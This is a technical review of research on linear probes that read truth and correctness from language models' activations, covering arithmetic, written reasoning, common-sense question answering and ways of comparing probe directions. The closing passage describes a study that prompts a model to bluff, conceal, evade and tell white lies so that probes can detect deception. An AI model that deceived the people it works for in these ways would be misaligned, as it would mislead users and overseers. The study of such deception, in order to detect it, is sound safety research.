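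The larger Llama does much better on two operations. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly answered at least 96% of additions and subtractions with three numbers without writing any steps. With two numbers, it correctly answered 81% of divisions and 74% of multiplications, but only 52% of subtractions. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the others unless the format matters, and the prompts for two and three numbers did differ in their spacing. The two-operation task mixes all four operations, so it includes both problems that this model almost always solves and problems that it often gets wrong. We can't attribute the whole decline in the probes' scores to the model's arithmetic errors.

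### Calculating correctly without checking

A model can also add correctly and still fail to detect that a stated answer is wrong. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama that Poulis and colleagues used. Each prompt contained a short worked problem that involved adding two single-digit numbers, and the model had to label the solution valid or invalid. All four models could do every sum.

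The models were much better at detecting a mismatch between two numbers in the text than at detecting a wrong sum. When the text contained "5 + 8 = 13" but ended with Jane having 16 apples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama usually detected the error. When the text contained "5 + 8 = 16" and ended with Jane having 16, all the models had trouble, and the smallest Qwen model was right in only 12% of cases.

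Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two numbers. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the comparison. They then took the smallest model's activation from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, and added it back at layer 1 on the next digit. Accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 points.

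A statement like "37 + 15 = 52" gives the answer only once, so these heads have no second number to compare. The model has to finish the sum before it can check the statement, which leaves few layers for the check. This would explain why the truth of arithmetic appears so late in Poulis and colleagues' probes, and why it fades when a statement has several operations, even in a model that gets the sum right when asked for it. It also means a high score for producing answers, like the one Mamidanna and colleagues measured, is an upper limit on the share of statements the model has judged.

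The same experiment suggests that computed truth need not be stored in a special form. When the researchers supplied the result early enough, the model used its usual mechanisms to give the right verdict. But they tested only sums of two single-digit numbers, and they measured verdicts without looking for a truth direction.

### When the model writes out its steps

If the model fails because it runs out of layers, letting it write down intermediate results should help, because it can use each result when computing later tokens. Several studies have probed models during this kind of reasoning. Since the model writes the solution itself, these studies measure whether its answer is correct, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for statements.

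Whether a model's answer will be correct becomes easier to predict from its activations as the solution proceeds. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solve school word problems in numbered steps, and trained classifiers to predict whether the final answer would be right. Activations from the first two or three steps gave an average AUROC of at most 0.63 across layers. Features from the last steps and the point just before the answer gave an average of 0.83, and 0.87 at the best layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across network depth, with probes for mistakes in written reasoning close to chance in early layers and 80–90% accurate in later ones.

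*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes read a model's activations just after the question, before it started writing, and predicted whether its answer would be right. The probes did better than chance on trivia, but correctness was harder to predict for mathematical reasoning. A model can recognise a question it has the answer to, but whether it gets a calculation right may depend on mistakes it hasn't made yet.

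A model can write a wrong answer even when it has the information needed for the right one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) examined arithmetic reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The activations at individual tokens of the reasoning were often enough to elicit the right answer, even when the reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

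To test what different tasks have in common, Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the activation at each token of a written solution into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. For the Llama model, linear probes separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks, and 0.88 on multistep arithmetic.

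Transfer between kinds of task was weaker, and weakest for arithmetic:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logical, temporal, spatial, causal or linguistic tasks | Another of these five kinds | 0.62–0.75 |
| Arithmetic | The other five kinds | 0.55–0.60 |
| The other five kinds | Arithmetic | 0.55–0.63 |

This is some of the better evidence that computation leaves a signal of its own. The arithmetic probe's score of 0.88 shows that the information is present, so the weak transfer can't be due to the model not having done the work. However, the label marks whether an activation helps the model solve the problem, not whether a claim is true. An activation could help by containing an intermediate number, which would have no counterpart in a task about the order of events. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that multistep computation may give the arithmetic activations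 a structure that other tasks lack.

Even within one arithmetic task, "correct" can mean more than one thing. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 3 million parameters on a puzzle that involves combining up to six given numbers to reach a target. The model can backtrack when a path fails. They trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the average AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. They also looked for a direction that indicated whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers. The two directions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarity peaking at around 0.5.

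They then tried to improve the model's answers by adding the correctness directions to its activations. On 256 test problems, no setting in their main comparison corrected more than five answers, and the settings that corrected five also made three or four correct answers wrong. A probe can therefore find a direction that tracks correctness even when the model makes no obvious use of it. The model is tiny and handles only this puzzle, so the result may not carry over to a general language model.

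### Larger models and reasoning models

Poulis and colleagues found the same difficulty boundary in all four of their models, but the largest has 9 billion parameters and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such training seems to affect how fast accuracy falls with extra steps. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model got 74% of one-step calculations about medical data right and 55% of three-step ones, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 fell only from 96% to 93%.

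Newer models can also do more without writing out intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete in a single step. It finds that this length has been doubling every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. A boundary at three cities may thus reflect small models released in 2024 more than language models in general.

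The two readings imply different results for larger models. If the small models failed because they hadn't worked out the answer, a probe trained on city facts should begin to work on longer lists as models learn to count them. If models mark computed truth along a separate direction, the probe should keep failing even when the model judges every statement correctly. Researchers could run much the same test on the small models today by asking for a verdict on each counting statement and applying the fact-trained probe only to the statements the model judges correctly. They would have to collect the verdicts in a separate run and probe the bare statements, because asking for a verdict changes the directions.

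## Common-sense, factual and mathematical question answering

None of the tests described so far covers everyday common sense. FLEED's "commonsense" items were moral judgments, and Poulis and colleagues' harder tasks were about cities and sums. Most of the evidence on how models represent truths about ordinary objects and events comes from question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | What the question asks for |
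|---|---|
| PIQA | The workable way to reach a practical goal |
| COPA | The more plausible cause or effect of an event |
| Story Cloze | The right ending for a four-sentence story |
| HellaSwag | The natural continuation of a description |
| CommonsenseQA | One of five answers to a question about everyday knowledge |
| Winogrande | The noun that a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large" |

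Researchers use question-answering datasets in two ways. Some studies give the model a right or wrong answer and probe its activations as it reads the answer, much like the tests on statements. Others probe its activations on answers it wrote itself. Both kinds of study have found poor transfer, but possibly for different reasons.

### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that needs no truth labels, because people who write labels make mistakes and can't check everything. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a yes-no question and makes two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". A linear probe turns the activation of each text into a probability that the text is true, written $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two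 losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2,\qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for an answer and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could just detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No".

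They tested the method on ten datasets. PIQA, COPA and Story Cloze require common sense, and the others cover sentiment, news topics, inference from a passage and reading comprehension. Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' own preferred answers, corrected for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The probe did worse on GPT-J, with 61.7% against 78.1% for logistic regression. GPT-J is the only one of the five that is a pure next-token predictor like today's chat models.

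Burns and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on every other one. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points higher than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They took this as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task.

The losses are equally low for any feature that takes opposite values in the "Yes" and "No" texts, such as whether the answer is the one a particular group of people would give, so low losses don't show that the feature is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

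The scoring is also lenient. The method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one. A direction that ranks correct answers higher for reviews and lower for stories would therefore score well on both. In follow-up experiments on two of the models, even random directions were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets under this rule. Transfer should be judged against that figure as well as against 50%.

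### Eighteen datasets and three prompt formats

A larger replication used 18 datasets and one model, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Eight datasets came from Burns and colleagues, five from Marks and Tegmark, and five from a paper on "representation engineering", which reads and edits concepts in a model's activations. Using eight ways of finding a direction at each of ten layers gave about 1,500 probes, each trained on one dataset and tested on all 18.

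The measure was recovered accuracy, a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of a probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means at layer 21 trained on DBpedia-14, recovered 92.8% on average. The task in DBpedia-14 is to say what kind of thing a short text describes.

Recovered accuracy overstates how well weak probes do on hard datasets. If a directly trained probe gets 70% right, guessing recovers 71% of that accuracy, and a probe needs only 56% accuracy to recover 80%. The 36% figure is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it would be hard to reach 92.8% with weak probes unless most of the datasets are hard.

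The datasets also clustered by the paper they came from. Subjects can be quite different within a cluster, since the datasets from Burns and colleagues range from film reviews to news topics, but their prompts all pose a question with two options and end with one of them. The representation-engineering prompts instead end with "The probability of the answer being plausible is", and Marks and Tegmark's datasets are bare statements. If the kind of truth determined the direction, we would expect inference questions to cluster together, whichever paper they came from.

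The pattern agrees with Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking for a verdict changes the direction a probe finds. But the pattern is only suggestive, because format and subject partly coincide. Marks and Tegmark's datasets are all simple facts about places, words and numbers, so they could cluster because of their format or their subject. Separating the two effects would require putting the same questions into all three formats.

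### Training on forty-one datasets

A probe that Liu and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was right worked better, with an accuracy of 63%. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of TruthfulQA, and tried to prevent this by varying the training data.

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 groups of similar tasks. They trained on 14 groups, containing 41 datasets, and tested on the other three, containing eight. The models were given every answer, right or wrong. In multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers were the other options. For questions without options, GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers, which were meant to be plausible. Accuracy on the test groups rose with the number of training groups, reaching about 70% in the 7-billion-parameter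 chat version of Llama 2. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

The table compares the paper's difference-of-means probe with a simpler method that accepts an answer when the model gives it a high enough probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test dataset | Llama 2 7B chat: probability | Llama 2 7B chat: probe | Mistral 7B: probability | Mistral 7B: probe |
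|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 57.6% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 69.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| SciQ (school science) | 68.1% | 82.6% | 60.5% | 87.4% |
| Story Cloze (common sense) | 57.0% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 49.3% | 59.5% | 50.4% | 69.0% |
| COPA (common sense) | 72.5% | 71.0% | 88.0% | 81.0% |

The probe is about as accurate on common sense as on facts, averaging 68% on common sense and 71% on facts in the Llama model, and 74% and 76% in Mistral. On COPA, the answer's probability does better than the probe, which makes sense because COPA tests which event is more plausible.

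This is weaker evidence than it seems that one direction covers both kinds of truth, because the training data already contained plenty of common sense. PIQA, CommonsenseQA, Winogrande and several similar datasets were all in the 14 training groups. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can handle a new format of common-sense question, not whether a probe trained only on facts would work on common sense. The probe also doesn't use a single direction in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, kept the one or two best heads for each training dataset, and joined their outputs into one long list. Their hyperplane divides that combined space.

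Dataset-specific features remained important. When the training data also included the test dataset, logistic regression improved from 69% to 79%, while the difference of means improved only from 70% to 72%. More than half of logistic regression's gain came from two news-summary datasets. GPT-4 wrote the wrong summaries in both, so logistic regression may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. This cue would not help on the common-sense tests, which take their wrong answers from the original multiple-choice options.

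### Science exams and sentence endings

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the researchers again supplied the answers but fitted one direction per dataset. They wrote each question and candidate answer in a fixed format, then subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers. Fifty questions were enough to fit a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate furthest along the direction, and they compared the results with choosing the candidate the model gives the highest probability.

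They fitted a direction to ARC, a set of science exam questions, and applied it to other datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to choosing by probability.

| Test dataset | Direction fitted on | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School biology (MMLU) | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history (MMLU) | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
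| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The ARC direction works on history as well as biology, so it isn't limited to science. On HellaSwag, it performs worse than the model's probabilities. The researchers conclude that models represent common-sense coherence along a direction orthogonal, or slightly opposed, to the one for factual correctness.

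The HellaSwag rows don't support so strong a conclusion. Even a direction fitted on HellaSwag fails to beat the model's probabilities in two of the three models, so much of the shortfall isn't due to transfer. The fair comparison is between the two directions on HellaSwag, where the ARC direction scores 10 to 17 points lower. The researchers also measured angles only among the ARC, biology and TruthfulQA directions, so the claim about common sense rests on transfer alone. HellaSwag also favors methods based on probability, because the correct answer is the most natural continuation of a text, which is almost exactly what a language model learns to assign probability to.

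TruthfulQA gives stronger evidence for a separate direction, since a direction fitted on it gains about 40 points there and the ARC direction at most 13. But some of that gap could come from quirks of the dataset. Joshi and colleagues noted that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern that a direction fitted on TruthfulQA can use but one fitted on ARC can't.

Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the directions for the three datasets had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Yet a direction can improve accuracy on another dataset even when the cosine is near zero: in the Qwen model, the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Format also mattered. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, a format unlike the one the direction came from, using the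 ARC direction to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy. The model's default answer gave 36.0%, and picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%.

### Probing the model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues let the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely. Their ten datasets test different skills. TriviaQA and a set of questions about film casts require factual recall. In Winogrande and Winobias, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, and in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another. The datasets also include mathematical word problems and film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

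They found that the signal is strongest at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Mistral answered correctly. Instead of a probe, the last column uses the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer, a measure of its confidence.

| Dataset | Skill | Probe before the answer | Probe at the answer | Model's confidence |
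|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Movies | Factual recall | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Winobias | Common sense | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| MNLI | Common sense | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Orgad and colleagues then tested every probe on every other dataset. They scored each transfer by the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a reversed ranking counted as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this rule would produce that result even for directions unrelated to correctness. Few transfers scored higher than confidence alone. Those that did were mostly between datasets that test the same skill. Probes transferred among the factual recall datasets, and among Winogrande, Winobias and MNLI. Puzzlingly, probes trained on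 TriviaQA worked on mathematics, but not the other way round.

They conclude that models have many truthfulness mechanisms, each tied to a skill. But subtracting the confidence score's result makes their test uneven. A probe has to beat 0.87 on film reviews but only 0.48 on Winogrande, so one that transfers moderately well to both would fail on the reviews and succeed on Winogrande. A probe can also match the confidence score without using the same information. Still, the result on the common-sense datasets is more informative because the threshold there is low. A factual probe needed only a modest signal to beat confidence on Winogrande, and it generally didn't.

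"Common sense" here means working out references and inferences within a short text. None of the three datasets tests everyday knowledge, such as the fact that glass breaks on stone. The Winobias sentences pair two professions with a pronoun, and models tend to choose the profession that fits a gender stereotype. A probe could therefore predict mistakes by detecting that the right answer goes against the stereotype.

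### Seven tasks and their sparse probes

Azizian and colleagues also probed the models' own answers, using versions of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Their seven datasets covered general questions (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder word problems (GSM8K). None was a common-sense dataset.

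Probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge sets but poorly between those sets and biology or mathematics. Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained.

Azizian and colleagues then fitted sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in an activation. They replaced the penalty on squared weights with one on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Accuracy did not drop. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, and most other pairs shared less than 15%. The researchers read this as further evidence that each task has its own geometry of truth. But when several numbers contain much the same information, a sparse probe keeps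 one and drops the others, and a slightly different dataset can change which one it keeps. Two probes can therefore use different numbers to detect the same signal.

Azizian and colleagues also tested whether the direction for one task could be built from the directions for the other six. The best weighted sum they found did worse than a probe trained on the task itself, and they conclude that the task's direction lies outside the space the others span. The same result would occur if every direction were part shared and part task-specific, because no combination of the other six would supply the specific part of the seventh.

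One of their results counts against fully separate geometries. A single probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did the plain sum of the seven. Azizian and colleagues argue that the sum works because the directions are perpendicular and don't interfere. But directions that point the same way wouldn't interfere either, and adding them would strengthen the signal. The result shows that the seven directions don't oppose one another, which could be true whether they are perpendicular or aligned.

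The drop on unseen tasks matters most for detecting errors. Probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. Adding 16 small neural networks, with a mechanism for choosing among them, did not improve transfer. A calibration method that assumes little about the new task reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted to 24%.

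### What a correctness probe can read instead of truth

A probe trained on a model's own answers can succeed by detecting how hard the question is. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and half of the questions are easy. Three-quarters of its right answers are then to easy questions, and seven-eighths of its wrong answers are to hard ones. A probe that detects only whether the question is easy has an AUROC of

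$$0.75\times0.875+\tfrac12\left(0.75\times0.125+0.25\times0.875\right)\approx0.81$$

The probe learns nothing about the answer, yet its score is in the range that Orgad and colleagues report for trivia. If every question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, the same probe would score 0.5.

Orgad and colleagues' table suggests that real probes do use such information. At the last token of the question, before the model has made any claim that could be true or false, probes already predict whether the answer will be correct with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.96. They may be detecting signs of difficulty, such as an obscure person, a sum with many steps, or a pronoun that goes against a stereotype. These signs differ from one skill to the next, so a probe that relies on them would transfer from one trivia dataset to another but fail on arithmetic, which is the pattern both groups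 found.

The probe seems to detect more than a question's difficulty, because its scores rise when it reads the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question from TriviaQA, Winobias and Math, and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. Difficulty can't help with this choice, because all 30 answers are to the same question.

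Another possibility is that the probes detect the model's confidence. The last column of the table shows that confidence predicts correctness fairly well for trivia, mathematics and film reviews, but no better than guessing for the three common-sense datasets. If a probe trained on trivia learned mainly to detect confidence, it would have some success on mathematics and none on Winogrande. This may be why TriviaQA probes worked on Math, but it does not explain why Math probes failed on TriviaQA.

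Orgad and colleagues' results on types of error support the same conclusion. They sorted TriviaQA questions by how the model's 30 sampled answers varied, and trained probes on the model's activations to identify each type. The probes identified questions where the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. They were therefore much better at detecting that a model was unsure than that it was consistently wrong.

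A bias towards one answer could also produce a high score. Suppose a model calls nearly every film review positive. Its answers are then right for positive reviews and wrong for negative ones, so a probe that detects a review's sentiment predicts correctness almost perfectly. The same could happen with MNLI, which has only three possible answers. Such a probe would be useless on any other task, or its predictions would be mostly wrong on a dataset where the model has the opposite bias.

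### How much of the conflict this explains

The studies of statements used simple claims, such as where a city is, that the model can nearly always classify correctly, so what the model represents as true closely matches what is true. The questions in Orgad's and Azizian's studies are harder, and the model itself produced every wrong answer. If a model has learned a false fact, its activations may represent the false answer as true. A direction that perfectly tracked what the model represents as true would then score that answer as highly as a right one.

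Suppose a model represents all its correct answers as true, along with a share *c* of its wrong answers. A perfect truth direction would then have an AUROC of 1 − *c*/2, because it would rank a correct answer above one of those wrong answers only half the time. If *c* were 0.6, the AUROC would be 0.70. A probe trained on correctness would do better by also using cues about difficulty and confidence that are specific to its dataset, but it would lose this advantage on other datasets. This fits Lu's finding that the direction for a model's own judgement transferred between subjects while the direction for correctness did not.

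This account explains part of the conflict. In Liu and colleagues' data, the TruthfulQA probe failed although every answer was supplied, so the difficulty of the questions could hardly have misled it. Quirks of a single dataset are a more likely cause, and more varied training data helped. When probes were trained on the models' own answers, training on several tasks did not make up for leaving out the task being tested. We would expect this contrast if supplied answers share a truth signal and the models' own errors have less in common. But Liu and colleagues had 41 training datasets and Azizian and colleagues had six, so the variety of training data could also explain it. None of these studies trained probes on both supplied answers and the models' own answers to the same questions.

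The evidence on common sense is thinner than the number of datasets suggests. HellaSwag is a poor test because even a direction trained on it does badly, and Liu and colleagues' probe had common-sense questions in its training data. Orgad and colleagues found separate signals for common sense and factual recall, but only for a model's own errors, and they tested common sense with puzzles about pronouns and inference. Cho and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their held-out datasets included common-sense questions, and their probes transferred much better after training on several other datasets. This favours a direction shared by facts and common sense, at least when the model did not write the answers itself.

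## Comparing the directions with each other

A transfer test compares two probes by how they score new statements. Researchers can also compare the probes' weights by measuring the angle between them. Azizian and colleagues put the word "orthogonal" in their title because the angles between their probes were close to 90 degrees. But different ways of measuring the angle can give opposite answers for the same pair of probes.

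### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A\cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.011 for the 8,192 numbers in an activation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Unrelated probes should therefore have cosines near zero, but it is harder to determine whether probes that detect the same thing can also have cosines near zero.

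The cosine between two probes depends on the units of the activations. If we multiply the same coordinate of every activation by ten and divide its weight in every probe by ten, all the scores stay the same, but the cosines between the probes change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), raw cosines between the safety directions of two related models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which part of the data the researchers used. A few coordinates of the residual stream had very large values and dominated the cosines, so the researchers disregarded the raw cosines and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing the directions.

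### Weighting the angle by the test data

Ying and colleagues go further with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. The formula gives more weight to directions along which these activations vary more.

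Take two probes in two dimensions, (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their plain cosine is

$$\frac{1\times1+10\times(-10)}{101}=-\frac{99}{101}\approx-0.98$$

so they look almost exactly opposite. Now suppose the first number has a variance of 100 across the test activations, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. The Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{100\times1+0.01\times10\times(-10)}{100\times1+0.01\times100}=\frac{99}{101}\approx+0.98$$

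The second weight is ten times the first, but the second number varies so little that it typically changes each score by only about 1, while the first changes it by about 10. Both probes weight the first number the same way, so they rank the test statements in almost the same order. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

The same effect can make similar probes look perpendicular. Suppose two probes each give a weight of 1 to a number that tracks truth, and each also has its own random weights, of total length 10, spread over thousands of other numbers. Their plain cosine is about 1/101, or 0.01. If the number that tracks truth has a variance of 1 and each of the others has a variance of 0.0001, the probes' scores correlate at 0.99. Logistic regression can produce weights like these when it has more dimensions than examples and only a small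 penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues fitted their probes under these conditions.

They compared both measures with the AUROC of every transfer in their main experiment. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets. Transfer from definitions to empirical facts was nearly perfect and transfer from sycophancy to definitions was poor, but the plain cosine differed little between the two.

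Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, of which only a few mattered. They trained one probe, constructed others at various angles to it, and tested all of them on the same data. They did this for five kinds of distribution, ranging from an evenly spread Gaussian cloud to skewed data with many extreme values. The R² was between 0.96 and 1.00 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.01 and 0.55 for the plain cosine.

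### What a near-zero cosine shows

A plain cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately. This weakens part of the case made by Azizian and colleagues, who found that the plain cosines between their probes correlated only moderately with transfer. Ying and colleagues argue that plain cosine was the wrong measure. The weakness of plain cosine as evidence also helps explain how, in *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction fitted to science exams could improve accuracy on biology despite being nearly perpendicular to the biology direction.

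But the correction doesn't affect the failed transfers. Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly on unseen tasks, so a measure that closely tracks transfer would also give low values for those pairs of tasks. Their evidence for separate directions now rests on transfer, and transfer results are hard to interpret.

Pandey responds differently to a cosine of about 0.1 between trained probes, and argues that differences of means would keep only the shared part. Vicidomini's negation test shows that this isn't always true. The test's affirmative and negated directions were differences of means, yet they pointed partly in opposite ways. This happened because a difference of means keeps any feature that separates true from false within a dataset, including one that reverses in another dataset.

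The Mahalanobis cosine also changes with the test data, so no single angle between two truth directions holds for every use of the model. For example, Bürger and colleagues' general and polarity-sensitive directions would have a positive cosine on affirmative statements and a negative one on negated statements, where the order of true and false along the polarity-sensitive direction reverses.

### Whether the measure is independent of transfer

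*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves that the R² of 0.98 follows from how linear probes work, so it is not a discovery about how models organise truth. All three researchers also co-wrote the original study.

To compute the measure, researchers need a reference probe trained on the test domain. With thousands of dimensions, such a probe separates the examples it was trained on almost perfectly, so its scores are nearly the same as the true and false labels. Correlating another probe's scores with the reference probe's scores is then much the same as correlating them with the labels. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately

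$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)\approx\frac{\text{mean score of true}-\text{mean score of false}}{2\times\text{standard deviation of all scores}}$$

AUROC also depends on the gap between true and false scores. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, and *s* is the gap divided by the standard deviation within the groups, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Mahalanobis cosine is $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both curves flatten as the gap grows, and the bends nearly cancel:

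| Gap *s* | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Near the middle of the range, AUROC rises by about 0.56 for each unit of Mahalanobis cosine. Mahalanobis cosine is therefore nearly a rescaled AUROC, so it isn't independent evidence that two kinds of truth share a direction.

If the relation comes from the mathematics of probes, it should also hold for concepts unrelated to truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested this on 24 datasets. To avoid circularity, they fitted the reference probe and the covariance on half of each test dataset and measured AUROC on the other half.

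| Model | Datasets | R², Mahalanobis | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Gender of writer or person described | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | General language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The relation with transfer weakened when the reference direction was a difference of means instead of a trained probe, with the R² falling to 0.79. Using only the variance of each number, and ignoring how the numbers vary together, lowered the R² to 0.44 on the truthfulness datasets, no better than the plain cosine. Dividing each number by its standard deviation is therefore not enough to recover the relation.

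The reference probe needs labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those can run the transfer test instead. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest replacing the probe with a direction found without labels, for example by contrast-consistent search, but they leave this to future work. For now the measure is mainly useful for explaining why plain cosines are misleading.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, computed a closely related quantity for deception. They trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, one for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. For each kind, they wrote an honest and a deceptive system prompt and put each before the same factual statements. They left out the last five tokens of every statement so that the probes couldn't learn whether it was true.

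They then correlated the probes' scores across all the replies in ten deception datasets, and the probes for deception fell into four groups. The six probes in one group, which included evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with each other. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 kinds draw on a smaller number of underlying directions. But pooling the datasets could exaggerate the agreement, since two probes that both score one dataset higher than another can correlate even if they disagree within each dataset.

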